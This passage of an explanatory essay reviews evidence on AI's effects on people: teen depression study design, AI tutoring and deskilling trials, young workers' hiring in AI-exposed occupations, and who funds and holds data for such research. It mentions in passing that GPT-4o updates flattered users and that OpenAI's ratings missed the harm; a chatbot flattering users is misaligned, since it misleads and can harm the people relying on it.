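Nearly all the people in these experiments were adults, as were the men the Public Health Service examined in 1925. Teenagers may be more susceptible, and Zhang and colleagues cite a national survey in which about three-quarters of American teenagers had tried an AI companion.

Parikh and colleagues sketch a study of whether sustained chatbot use leads to depression in 13- to 17-year-olds. It would enrol only adolescents never diagnosed with depression, so that any new case would have begun after the study started. The researchers would measure chatbot use over 12 months with questionnaires and also with usage data from phones, because people misremember their screen time. A new case would be a doctor's diagnosis of depression or a score of 11 or more on a standard questionnaire. The researchers would also record each participant's earlier mental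 health, family circumstances, social media use and friendships, since any of these might affect both chatbot use and depression.

The hardest part is that mood and chatbot use can affect each other repeatedly. A girl might feel low in March, start confiding in a chatbot in April and become depressed in June. An analysis that ignores her mood in March might attribute the depression to the chatbot when it was already developing. But if heavy chatbot use in January had caused the low mood in March, adjusting for that mood would hide part of the chatbot's effect. Parikh and colleagues therefore call for statistical methods designed for exposures that change over time. These methods need frequent measurements of both mood and use, so surveys only at the start and end of the year would not be enough.

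The chatbot would also change during the study. Someone who used ChatGPT throughout 2025 talked to several versions of GPT-4o and then GPT-5, which differed in how much they flattered people. A study lasting several years would have to record which product and version each teenager used and for what purpose, or it would average together different exposures. It would also need to track sleep, exercise and time with friends to find out whether any harm came from the chatbot itself or from spending less time on these activities.

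The study would have to be large. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 8% of light users and 10% of heavy users became depressed over the study period. For a yes-or-no outcome, the SD is √(p × (1 − p)), where p is the average rate, here 9%. This gives an SD of 0.286, and Lehr's formula gives

n ≈ 16 × (0.286 ÷ 0.02)² ≈ 3,300 people in each group

If the difference were one percentage point instead of two, each group would need about 12,400 teenagers. If only 37% of participants stayed to the end, as in the Character.AI study, researchers would have to recruit nearly 9,000 teenagers per group even to finish with 3,300. They would also have to start soon, while enough teenagers still rarely use chatbots to be compared with those who use them every day.

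## AI assistance, learning and professional skill

Of the suspected effects of AI, a loss of ability most resembles what lead did to children, though the cause would be different. Lead damages the developing brain, whereas people who let a chatbot do their thinking may only miss practice, which they could make up later. But if millions of people each became slightly less skilled, the effect would also be subclinical, and it would be hard to notice as long as everyone still had the chatbot.

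### Ability with the tool and without it

People can do a task better with AI but then do worse when they work alone. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about a thousand high-school maths students. Those who practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on the exam that followed, when everyone worked alone.

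A teacher who marked only the practice problems would have seen a large improvement. AI companies also lack a measure of what people can do without AI. Anthropic's published data on more than four million conversations shows which tasks people bring to its chatbot, but not whether they could still do those tasks alone. In Fan's review, none of the datasets on general chatbots with millions of conversations measured unaided ability, and the experiments that did had at most about a thousand participants.

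One explanation for the drop is that effort is part of learning. Learners often retain knowledge longer when they have to recall it and find their own mistakes, although this makes practice feel harder. Bastani's team also tested a chatbot that gave hints instead of solutions. Students who used that version did 127% better in practice and did not do detectably worse on the exam.

Other trials have found that AI helps people learn. Fan cites one by Contractor and Reyes in which 211 people took supervised tests, and those who had used an assistant beforehand scored 0.27 standard deviations higher without its help. But in another trial, Barcaui found that people who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later. Fan concludes that nobody can yet say whether AI is raising or lowering ability across a population.

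For some skills, unaided ability may not matter if the tool is always available, as with long division after the pocket calculator. Unaided ability matters more when people have to catch the AI's mistakes, because checking an answer takes much of the same knowledge as producing one.

### Three tutoring trials

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 students in 48 maths classrooms in Sierra Leone. Within each school and grade, researchers randomly chose half the classrooms and asked their teachers to use Gemini's tutoring mode in half of the maths lessons for eight weeks. The teacher introduced the topic, pairs of students worked with Gemini on a shared device, and the class then discussed what they had learned. Gemini mostly asked guiding questions, and only 2.1% of its messages gave a direct solution.

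An outside organisation wrote and ran the tests. Students in the Gemini classrooms gained 0.26 standard deviations (SD) more than the others, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to the 60th. Google equates this to between 1.2 and 1.7 years of extra progress, which implies that a typical year in poorer countries adds only about 0.15 to 0.21 SD. With the margin of error, the gain could be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.49 SD, or from about two months to more than two years of progress. The AEA RCT Registry, a public register of trials, lists 1,423 students with results from both tests, about a fifth fewer than enrolled. Students who were already good at maths gained more.

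*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a trial in Tennessee that lasted two school years. Researchers randomly assigned whole grades in 18 middle schools to practise on the website Khan Academy during daily remedial maths sessions. The site's AI tutor, Khanmigo, coaches students without giving answers. Students in the assigned grades gained about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year more than students in the other grades. Khan Academy practice without AI seems to produce similar gains.

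Nearly all students tried the AI tutor, but the typical student messaged it on only a third of practice days, and in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were one- or two-word answers or clicks on suggested prompts. The trial is therefore good evidence for structured maths practice at about $15 per student per year, but it provides little evidence of what students would learn if they used the AI tutor more seriously.

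The third trial had the most worrying result. The University of Maryland had built a study assistant on GPT-4o and wanted to test it before offering it to all 40,000 students. In autumn 2025, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly assigned half of 30 instructors, who taught 2,379 students in total, to add the assistant to their courses (*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*). Within the same course, final grades were 0.37 SD lower in sections with the assistant. Across all courses the gap was 0.29 SD, though the evidence for this was weaker. Students with the assistant also took part much less in online quizzes, assignments and discussions.

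Only about 15% of the students who could use the assistant ever did so. If the whole drop in grades came from using it, the average loss among those students would have to be:

0.37 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 2.5 SD

A loss that large would move an average student to the bottom 1% of the class, which is implausible. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, adds that about 40% of users opened the tool only once. Only two instructors ended the term with its tutoring mode switched on, so for nearly everyone else it just answered questions.

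The assistant could have lowered grades indirectly, for example if students took its arrival as permission to use other chatbots. The result could also plausibly be due to chance, because instructors grade and teach differently, and randomly assigning 30 instructors evens out those differences much less reliably than randomly assigning 2,379 students would. The university's provost told Palmer that the study had no clear findings (*Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*, 2026), and the university has held off on a wider release.

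### Why the results differ

| Trial | Who decided when to use the AI | Amount of use | Outcome measured | Effect (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | Teachers, in planned lessons | About 15 hours in eight weeks | Independent maths test | +0.26 |
| Tennessee | Students, during compulsory practice | Messages on a third of practice days | District's maths test | +0.06 to +0.08 a year |
| Maryland | Students, at any time | 15% used it at least once | Course grades | −0.37 |

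Results were better where teachers directed the use of AI and students spent more time on it. This may explain the better results, but the trials differed in other ways too. Sierra Leone is short of qualified teachers, so Gemini may have helped more there. Many of the Tennessee students without Khanmigo were using other maths software. The Maryland instructors set the grades themselves, whereas the other two trials used standard tests.

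*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) provides stronger support for teacher direction. In the trial, which followed 7,200 students over three semesters, AI tools that instructors designed for their own classes improved results on supervised exams. Course evaluations did not change, so a university that relied on student satisfaction would have missed the benefit, just as OpenAI's user ratings did not reveal the harm from flattery.

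Restricting access to AI doesn't always help students learn. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, gave some of 334 university students an AI tutor while they prepared for an exam. Access raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations on average, and students who could use the tutor from the start did better than those who had to read the material alone first. *StudentBench* (2026) reports that AI tutors and human tutors produced equal gains on questions from the GRE, an entrance exam for American graduate schools.

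Looking only at the students who use a tool can also lead people to overrate it. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a study of 6,000 middle-school students in Arizona who had access to an AI maths tutor called Goblins. Those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar students who used it less. The more frequent users may have been keener on maths, so the organisation that commissioned the study hopes to run a randomised trial.

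### Learning to code with AI

People often learn skills at work while doing a job that someone wants finished quickly. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a Python library they had not used before. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

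The programmers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, according to Anthropic. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill programmers need for checking AI-written code. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of every session and sorted the AI users by how they had worked. Those who left the coding or debugging to the assistant averaged between 24% and 39% on the quiz. Those who asked it about concepts, or had it explain the code it wrote, averaged between 65% and 86%, about the same as or better than people without AI. These results fit those for the hint-giving chatbot in Bastani's trial, but they are weaker evidence. The sorting divided only 26 people into six patterns of use, and the participants chose their own approach, so more curious programmers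 may have both asked better questions and learned more.

The main result is more secure because it comes from random assignment, though its size is uncertain. By Lehr's formula, two groups of 26 can reliably detect only differences of about 0.78 SD. The gap was 0.74 SD, and significant effects found in small studies tend to be overestimates. The quiz also came right after the tasks, so it is not known whether the AI group would have caught up after a few weeks of using the library.

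### Doctors before and after AI

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied whether people can lose a skill they already have, whereas the programmers were learning a new one. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks through a camera for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, the researchers compared this rate at four Polish clinics before and after the clinics introduced software that highlights possible growths on the screen.

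The 19 doctors were experts who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After the software arrived, the date of the examination determined whether they used it, so the researchers could compare unaided examinations from the three months before its arrival with those from the three months after.

| Period and type of examination | Examinations | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
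| After AI, without it | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI, with it | 734 | 25.3% |

The rate at which doctors found adenomas without AI fell by 6 percentage points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5. If AI caused the drop, doctors working without it missed adenomas they would previously have found in about one in 17 patients examined. Those patients could not have known, and a clinic that used the software every day might not notice either, because it would have no unaided examinations to count.

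The study had no control group of clinics without AI over the same months, so something else may have changed. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may have hurried. The table also shows a lower detection rate with AI than the unaided rate had been before, although trials have generally found that this kind of software raises detection. Either the doctors' own skill fell by more than the software could make up, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations. The result doesn't establish that AI made these doctors worse, but it is a good reason to repeat the comparison elsewhere with control clinics.

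### The MIT essay experiment

The most famous study of AI and thinking is much weaker than its reputation suggests. For *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Nataliya Kosmyna of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and her colleagues recruited 54 adults aged 18 to 39 from universities around Boston and divided them into three groups of 18. One group used ChatGPT, one used a search engine and one used no tools. In each of three sessions, participants had 20 minutes to write an essay on a college entrance exam question. The researchers recorded the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp (EEG), which press reports often called a brain scan even though it does not produce an image of the brain.

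The ChatGPT group had the weakest connectivity, a statistical estimate of how much the signals at different electrodes influence one another. After the first session, 15 of its 18 members could not correctly quote a sentence from their own essay, compared with two in each of the other groups. People remember sentences they composed better than sentences they pasted in, so this gap is less alarming than it sounds. Lower connectivity during an easier task is also not a sign of damage.

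The claim of lasting harm depends on a fourth session, for which only 18 people returned. Nine of them had used ChatGPT in the earlier sessions and now wrote without it. Their connectivity was lower than that of people who had written unaided all along, but those people had already practised unaided three times, while the former ChatGPT users were doing so for the first time in the experiment. By Lehr's formula, a comparison between two groups of nine can reliably detect only differences of at least about 1.3 standard deviations.

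*Time* magazine reported in its headline that ChatGPT "may be eroding critical thinking skills", which the experiment did not test. Kosmyna's team asked journalists not to write that it showed chatbots making people stupid or harming their brains, although readers could easily draw that conclusion from the team's own subtitle, which refers to an "accumulation of cognitive debt". Researchers also repeat the finding without qualification. Parikh and colleagues, for example, cite it as showing that students who outsource cognitive tasks to AI have reduced neural connectivity.

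### Ten years of maths homework

The best long-term evidence so far comes from ALEKS, an online maths program that the publisher McGraw Hill sells to schools and colleges. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3.2 million learning records from 2015 to 2025. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill.

The study compared two kinds of problem. Students can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer within seconds. They cannot easily do that with a graph problem, which requires them to read a plot and move parts of it on the screen. Changes in teaching or in the students themselves should affect both kinds, so the graph problems serve as a control group.

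After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, students spent less and less time on word problems compared with graph problems. By autumn 2025 the relative drop was 27% for college students, 31% for high-school students and 9% for middle-school students. There was no relative drop for fifth graders, who are less likely to use chatbots on their own.

To check whether students were working faster because they had got better at word problems, the researchers turned to a version of ALEKS that more than 400 American colleges use to place new students in maths courses. Some colleges supervise this test and others let students take it alone. Students had sped up on word problems in the unsupervised test but not in the supervised one.

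They then looked at whether the answers were right. The odds of a correct answer to a word problem, relative to graph problems, fell by 25% on the supervised test and rose by 85% on the unsupervised one. For a question that 70% of students used to get right, that means:

supervised: odds of 2.33 × 0.75 = 1.75, or about 64% correct

unsupervised: odds of 2.33 × 1.85 = 4.32, or about 81% correct

A college that saw only the unsupervised scores would think its students had improved. AI use is the most natural explanation for unsupervised scores rising while supervised scores fell, because it is hard to see how a new curriculum or a weaker intake would cause both changes.

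The size of the loss is much less certain than its direction. The estimate uses only 6,698 answers, because the researchers included only questions that the program had assigned at random, and the margin of error runs from a 2% to a 44% fall in the odds. They did not observe who had used AI. Their record of supervised answers starts in mid-2020, so the baseline comes largely from the pandemic. Newer chatbots can read screenshots, so students may now be using AI on the graph problems too. If so, the control group is becoming exposed and the comparison will understate the effect, as it did when researchers compared children who had all breathed lead.

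### Tests that could show a slow decline

A test that could reveal a gradual loss of skill has to be supervised so that nobody uses AI, and its results have to be comparable with those from before late 2022. Among school tests, the best American candidate is the National Assessment of Educational Progress, which regularly tests representative samples of pupils in reading and maths. One branch of it has kept its content largely the same since the 1970s. PISA has tested 15-year-olds in dozens of countries since 2000. Both programmes therefore have earlier results to use as a baseline, which doctors did not have for lead.

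Large samples would let these tests detect small changes if analysts compared each round with a fixed early one. Suppose that ability fell by 0.01 SD a year. Lehr's formula gives the number of pupils needed in each round to detect the change:

after one year: 16 ÷ 0.01² = 160,000

after four years: 16 ÷ 0.04² = 10,000

The actual number of pupils needed would be higher, because pupils in the same school resemble one another. Still, a national survey could detect a decline over four years that would be practically invisible from one year to the next.

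Finding the cause would be harder. The average maths score in the richer countries that take part in PISA fell by a record 15 points between 2018 and 2022, when the pandemic closed schools and before most pupils could have used ChatGPT. If scores keep falling, AI will be only one of several possible causes. Researchers would need to know how much each pupil used AI and for what, and to look for a pattern like the one in ALEKS, where the tasks easiest to hand to a chatbot suffered most.

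Professional licensing exams are also supervised, and nearly everyone entering the profession has to take them. They could show whether new nurses, doctors or lawyers know less than earlier ones did, provided that researchers use the underlying scores rather than pass rates, since the authorities can move the pass mark. Changes to the exams can make results from different years hard to compare, though. The American nursing exam switched to a new format in April 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release.

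Most of these exams also come at the start of a career, so they would not detect a loss of skill like the one suspected in Poland. Clinics could look for it by doing colonoscopies without AI on randomly chosen days and tracking the detection rate. But if the software does find more adenomas, patients on those days would get a worse examination.

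## AI and the first jobs of young workers

Exams can show whether new professionals know less than earlier ones did, but professionals learn many of their skills in their first few years of work. If companies give beginners' tasks to AI and hire fewer beginners, young people lose both a salary and the chance to learn. A drop in hiring should be easier to find than a loss of skill, because employers already keep payroll records that go back to before ChatGPT and include each worker's age and job title, the two details researchers need. Hayhurst also relied on existing information in 1925, but Ohio's health commissioners knew only of cases that a doctor had recognised.

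### Payroll records and exposure scores

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses anonymised records from ADP, a payroll company whose American clients employ more than 26 million people. It follows a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. A second set, going back to 2018, covers more of the period before ChatGPT.

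Payroll records don't show whether AI could do someone's job, so the researchers gave each occupation an exposure score. Eloundou and colleagues had devised the score, using a US government list of the tasks that make up each occupation. GPT-4 judged whether a language model could halve the time a task takes, either by itself or only with extra software built around it. A task of the second kind counts half:

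exposure = (tasks a model could speed up alone + ½ × tasks that need extra software) ÷ all tasks

An occupation with 20 tasks, eight of the first kind and six of the second, would score (8 + 3) ÷ 20 = 0.55. Brynjolfsson and colleagues then sorted occupations into five bands, from least to most exposed. Software developers and bookkeeping clerks score high, and cleaners and manual labourers score low.

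The score is a guess about what a model could do and doesn't show what employers have done with AI. But the results were similar with five other measures, one of which came from people's conversations with Microsoft's Copilot.

### The 19% gap

Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed bands and grew by about 10% in the other three. Comparing the two gives the study's main figure:

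(1 − 0.11) ÷ (1 + 0.10) ≈ 0.81, or 19% lower

Young people's employment in jobs exposed to AI was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with their employment in less exposed jobs. Nearly half of this gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs, so it doesn't mean that 19% of young workers in exposed jobs lost them.

Older workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two bands most exposed to AI grew by about 10%. A general slump in those occupations is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, since it should have hurt older workers too.

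Anthropic's published data on conversations also show whether people hand over a whole task or work on it with the chatbot. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where users mostly handed tasks over, and the pattern was weaker among older workers. Where people mostly worked with the chatbot, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers.

### What an average hides

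The gap does not appear in the figures that usually make the news. The table shows changes in employment at the ADP firms from November 2022 to June 2026.

| Group | Change |
|---|---|
| All workers | +6% |
| All workers in the most exposed band | +4% |
| Workers aged 22–25 | −2% |
| Workers aged 22–25 in the three less exposed bands | +10% |
| Workers aged 22–25 in the two most exposed bands | −11% |

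Sorting workers only by occupation, or only by age, reveals a mild slowdown that could have many causes. The gap becomes obvious only when the researchers sort by both. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up less than 10% of the sample, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed bands, so the 11% fall cost at most

10% × 57% × 11% ≈ 0.6% of all jobs

while total employment grew by ten times as much.

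Sorting workers by both age and occupation takes a lot of data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried the same analysis with the government's monthly household survey and found mostly noise, because the survey reaches too few young people in each occupation.

### Jobs that nobody was offered

Someone who loses a job knows it, and may claim unemployment benefit or talk to a reporter. But if AI leads a firm to hire three graduates instead of five, the two people who would have got the other jobs see only a rejection, or no advertisement at all, and have no way to connect it with AI. Counting layoffs would miss them as well.

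Most of the evidence suggests that the change has come mainly through hiring rather than layoffs. In the ADP records, the gap between exposed and less exposed young workers arose from differences in hiring. Young people in the most exposed occupations became less likely to leave their jobs, by at least as much as those in the least exposed. An Irish government report also found that employers had adjusted mainly through hiring, not by displacing existing staff, according to Gizmodo.

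Employers' explanations are weak evidence for or against an effect of AI on jobs. Gizmodo reports that PwC's global chairman cited AI when the accounting firm dropped a plan to hire 100,000 people. It also reports that critics have accused other companies of using AI as a scapegoat for layoffs.

French records show that hiring can fall a long way while the number of employees barely changes. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues for France's central bank, compared more than 1,500 occupations using administrative records from January 2019 to March 2026. A language model scored each occupation. The score took into account how much expertise, physical presence and human contact the work needs, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*.

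Since November 2022, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 had fallen by 28.3% in the most exposed occupations and by 7.5% in the least exposed. The difference shrinks with age, Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) reports. But young people were also leaving permanent jobs less often, by 23% in the most exposed occupations and 6% in the least. Suppose that a group of firms with 1,000 employees in exposed jobs used to hire 100 people a year and lose 100:

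| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People hired | 100 | 72 |
| People leaving | 100 | 77 |
| Change in number of employees | 0 | −5 |

These firms offer 28 fewer jobs a year, but their workforce shrinks by only 0.5%. This is consistent with the study's other main result, that total employment did not differ significantly between firms reporting intensive AI use and other firms. The stable total is good evidence against mass replacement of workers so far, but it doesn't show that young applicants are unaffected.

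The French figures also don't show whether firms hired less because fewer people were leaving, or fewer people left because there were fewer jobs to move to. Either could happen without AI, but that would not explain why the change was larger in exposed occupations. Le Monde Informatique reports that firms made about 75,000 fewer permanent hires of young people a year in exposed occupations, but that is not an estimate of how many jobs were lost to AI.

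Studies of people who already have jobs can entirely miss an effect on first jobs. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* describes Danish research by Humlum and Vestergaard, who linked a survey of workers' chatbot use to official records. They found precisely estimated zero effects on individual earnings and hours. This is reassuring for the workers they followed, but it is weaker evidence about people who were never hired, because they had no workplace in which to use a chatbot.

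### Canada's weaker evidence

In November 2026 Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI was to blame for a fall in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI to blame for decline in youth hiring*. *The Weakest Link*, a CSLS report on young Canadians' job prospects, found that the slowing economy explained part of the problem.

A slowdown doesn't rule out a further effect of AI, however, so the size of the difference between the most and least exposed occupations matters. In France, hiring fell in both groups, but almost four times as much in the most exposed.

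Research by the Bank of Canada suggests that unemployed people in highly exposed occupations may have had more trouble finding work than those in less exposed ones, while people in both groups continued to lose or leave jobs at about the same rate. But the bank measured this from 2019, so some of the change may predate ChatGPT. An earlier Statistics Canada study, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025 regardless of an occupation's exposure. Total American employment also grew, so this result is compatible with job losses among young workers.

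### Interest rates, over-hiring and other rivals

Critics attacked the American study as soon as its first version came out in August 2025 (Fortune, 2026). Their main objection was about timing. US interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and technology firms that had hired heavily during the pandemic were cutting back. Either could have reduced the hiring of graduates.

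Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these explanations by adjusting for them. The table compares employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most and least exposed bands. This comparison differs slightly from the one behind the 19% figure and uses the firms with records back to 2018.

| Adjusted for | Gap (percentage points) | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | ±7 |
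| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | ±8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | ±9 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 | ±10 |
| All three | −8.0 | ±11 |

Adjusting for interest rates made almost no difference, partly because the occupations most sensitive to them, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI. The sensitivity measure is based on rate changes before 2020 and mainly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss how the 2022 rate rises affected office work. Still, the gap kept widening long after rates peaked. Over-hiring by technology firms is also a poor explanation, because leaving out computer occupations barely changed the result and leaving out technology firms reduced it only slightly.

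Remote work could hurt beginners if they are harder to train at a distance. Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that remote work accounted for much of the apparent effect of AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues did not find this in payroll data. They repeated Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could and concluded that the results differed mostly because the two teams used different data.

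Education is the most serious alternative explanation. Adjusting for the share of workers with degrees halves the gap, and after all three adjustments the margin of error includes zero. Perhaps the pandemic damaged students' education and employers became less keen on recent graduates. But AI is good at the written, standardised knowledge that universities teach, so adjusting for education may also remove part of AI's own effect. The same problem arises when a study of chatbots and depression adjusts for a teenager's mood. The data cannot show which interpretation is right, so the two estimates, about 18 and 9 points, are best treated as a range.

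The researchers also compared workers within the same firm. If a bank cuts hiring in every department because business is bad, the cut affects exposed and unexposed jobs alike and drops out of the comparison. Earlier versions of the study made this their main result, and *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) reported a 16% relative decline. After the team improved how it matched job titles to occupations, the within-firm estimates became less stable. They still point towards a decline, but their precision varies with the choice of firms. The 2026 version therefore leads with the simple gap, which was 19%, up from 15% a year earlier. The 16% and 19% figures measure different things, so they can't be compared directly.

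### The choice of baseline

The measured gap in job growth between occupations more and less exposed to AI also depends on the starting date. Suppose that less exposed occupations employed 100 young people in 2019, 80 during the pandemic and 100 afterwards, while more exposed occupations employed 100, 95 and 100. Measured from the pandemic, employment grew by 25% in the first group and about 5% in the second, so the more exposed occupations appear to have fallen 16% behind, even though both groups employ as many young people as in 2019.

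Dominski and Lee (2025) warn about this error in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*. Using nationally representative data, which they extended to mid-2026, they found no sign that exposed occupations were already losing young workers before generative AI. The relative decline appeared after the technology reached workplaces and was largest in the periods ending in 2026.

The ADP records show a pandemic distortion. Exposed occupations gained about 13 points relative to the least exposed occupations by mid-2020 and have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that loss reversed the boom, which was over by November 2022. The other 17 took exposed occupations below their relative level in 2018 and 2019.

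The size of the gap across the whole country is less certain. For 2022 to 2024, the gap was 13.2 points at the ADP firms but only 2.2 in the Census Bureau's large annual survey, with a margin of error running from a gap of 5.5 points to a small gain for exposed occupations. Chance alone doesn't explain that difference. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services (23.1 and 21.3 points) and disagree mainly about education, health and public administration. Part of the disagreement may come from changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey. The ADP firms are also larger than average, and young people may have found similar work at small new firms outside the sample. The finding is therefore fairly strong for office industries, but the ADP figure is doubtful as an estimate for the whole economy.

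### What would settle the dispute

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the ideal data would cover every job in the country, be updated often, and include each worker's age and occupation. Such data would settle how large the gap is. To find its cause, researchers would also need to know when each employer began using AI and for what.

If AI is responsible, each firm should hire fewer beginners only after it adopts AI. The drop should be larger than in the same occupations at similar firms that have not adopted it, and hiring of experienced staff should fall little or not at all. The ADP data can't be used to test this because the firms are anonymous. Using other data, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell relative to senior employment at firms that adopted AI, mainly because those firms hired fewer juniors. But firms choose whether to adopt AI, and those already planning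 to cut junior staff may be more likely to do so.

A randomised trial would remove that doubt. A large employer could introduce AI in some offices a year earlier than in others and choose the offices by lot. If each office normally hired ten beginners a year, chance would make the number vary by about √10, or 3.2. By Lehr's formula, detecting a fall of two hires would take

n ≈ 16 × (√10 ÷ 2)² = 40 offices in each group

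Real offices differ more than this, so the trial would have to be larger, but a national government or a big bank could run it. It would still miss some effects outside the employer, such as jobs lost when a competitor using AI takes a firm's customers, or new jobs at companies that AI makes it possible to start.

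## Who pays for research on AI's effects, and who holds the data

The study of young American workers used payroll records from ADP, whose business doesn't depend on chatbots. Researchers who study chatbots' flattery or their users' loneliness depend more on the companies that sell chatbots, which pay for some of the research and hold nearly all the records of what people type and what the chatbots reply. The lead industry also paid for research, including nearly all the lead work at Kehoe's laboratory, but it could not stop other scientists from measuring lead in blood.

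### Where the money goes

The largest sums that AI companies have announced are for testing models, not for studying the people who use them. In September 2026 Anthropic said that it and the consulting firm Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) describes work that includes trying to provoke models into misbehaving and testing their safeguards. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. It plans to study what models can do by themselves, investigate incidents and assess monitoring systems.

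Funders also support research on how AI affects people, but the sums are smaller or not reserved for research. In October 2025 ten American foundations, including MacArthur and Ford, pledged $500 million over five years to a programme called Humanity AI. It covers education, work, democracy, culture and security, and much of the money will probably go to projects other than research. In late 2025 OpenAI offered up to $2 million for outside studies of AI and mental health.

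| Source of money | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | At least $1 billion over five years (expected) | Evaluating AI models |
| Accenture | At least $1 billion over five years (expected) | Evaluating AI models |
| Ten foundations | $500 million over five years | AI's place in society, broadly |
| METR's backers | About $71 million | Evaluating AI models |
| OpenAI | Up to $2 million | Outside research on mental health |

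Anthropic's billion is $200 million a year, or 100 times OpenAI's whole offer for mental health. That comparison exaggerates the imbalance, because companies also employ researchers who study users, such as those who ran Anthropic's experiment with programmers, and their budgets do not seem to be public. It is also reasonable to spend more on testing models. A model that could help someone attack a power grid might do enormous damage at once, and looking for such abilities takes a lot of computing, which costs much more than surveys and payroll records.

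Governments pay for much of the research on AI and jobs. France's central bank, Statistics Canada and the Bank of Canada have all produced studies using their own staff and official records. The costs presumably come out of ordinary budgets, so there is no separate figure to compare with other funding. Universities also pay for some trials, and Maryland tested its own study assistant. Nobody appears to publish a total for research on AI's effects on people, so the industry's share can't be calculated. It is clearly smaller than the lead industry's share of lead research before 1970, which Needleman put at virtually all of it.

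Even well-funded research has no agreed way to stay independent of its funders. Anthropic acknowledges that there is "no settled system for funding independent evaluation". Its own rule, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), is that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture is an awkward fit for the spirit of that rule because it earns money by helping businesses adopt AI.

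### Who holds the records

Scientists could use a blood sample or a tooth to measure how much lead a child had absorbed, and they did not need Ethyl's permission. The measurement was technically difficult, as Patterson found. Researchers could also buy leaded gasoline and analyse it.

Unlike lead exposure, a person's chatbot use can't be measured with a blood test. The company that runs the chatbot knows how long the person has talked to it, what it replied, which version of the model replied, and under what instructions. Outsiders can test a chatbot, but the answers they get through the developer interface may differ from those that ordinary users get, as Klem and Peters found.

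Researchers can still get some usage data from users themselves. In the trial that took AI away from ChatGPT users, Zhao and colleagues collected conversations from people who agreed to share them. Surveys can also reach people missing from company data. Parikh and colleagues cite a survey of 1,163 American adults in which 57% used generative AI for at least one personal purpose. About 20% of college graduates used it daily, compared with 8% of people without a college education.

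But few people volunteer, and those who do can't report which version of a model they used. Parikh and colleagues suggest treating a company's changes to its product, such as new safety filters, as natural experiments. Researchers would need to know what changed and when, but OpenAI, for example, did not announce in advance the April 2025 update that made its model flatter users.

How much the dependence matters varies with the effect.

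| Suspected effect | Who knows how people use AI | Who can measure the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Chatbot companies | Researchers, by experiment |
| Loneliness | Chatbot companies, and users who share their records | Survey organisations |
| Lost skill | Chatbot companies and makers of school software | Schools and examining bodies |
| Fewer first jobs | Employers | Payroll companies and governments |

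In every row, somebody other than a chatbot company can measure the outcome. Research on AI therefore depends less on those companies than their hold on the logs would suggest. Outsiders mainly lack exposure records good enough to link to those outcomes.

A company also has an advantage that the lead industry never had, which is that it can run very large randomised trials at little cost. Suppose a company gave two versions of its chatbot to 400,000 users each, or 0.1% of 800 million people in all. Lehr's formula, rearranged, gives the smallest difference that the company could reliably detect:

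smallest difference ≈ 4 ÷ √n = 4 ÷ √400,000 ≈ 0.006 SD

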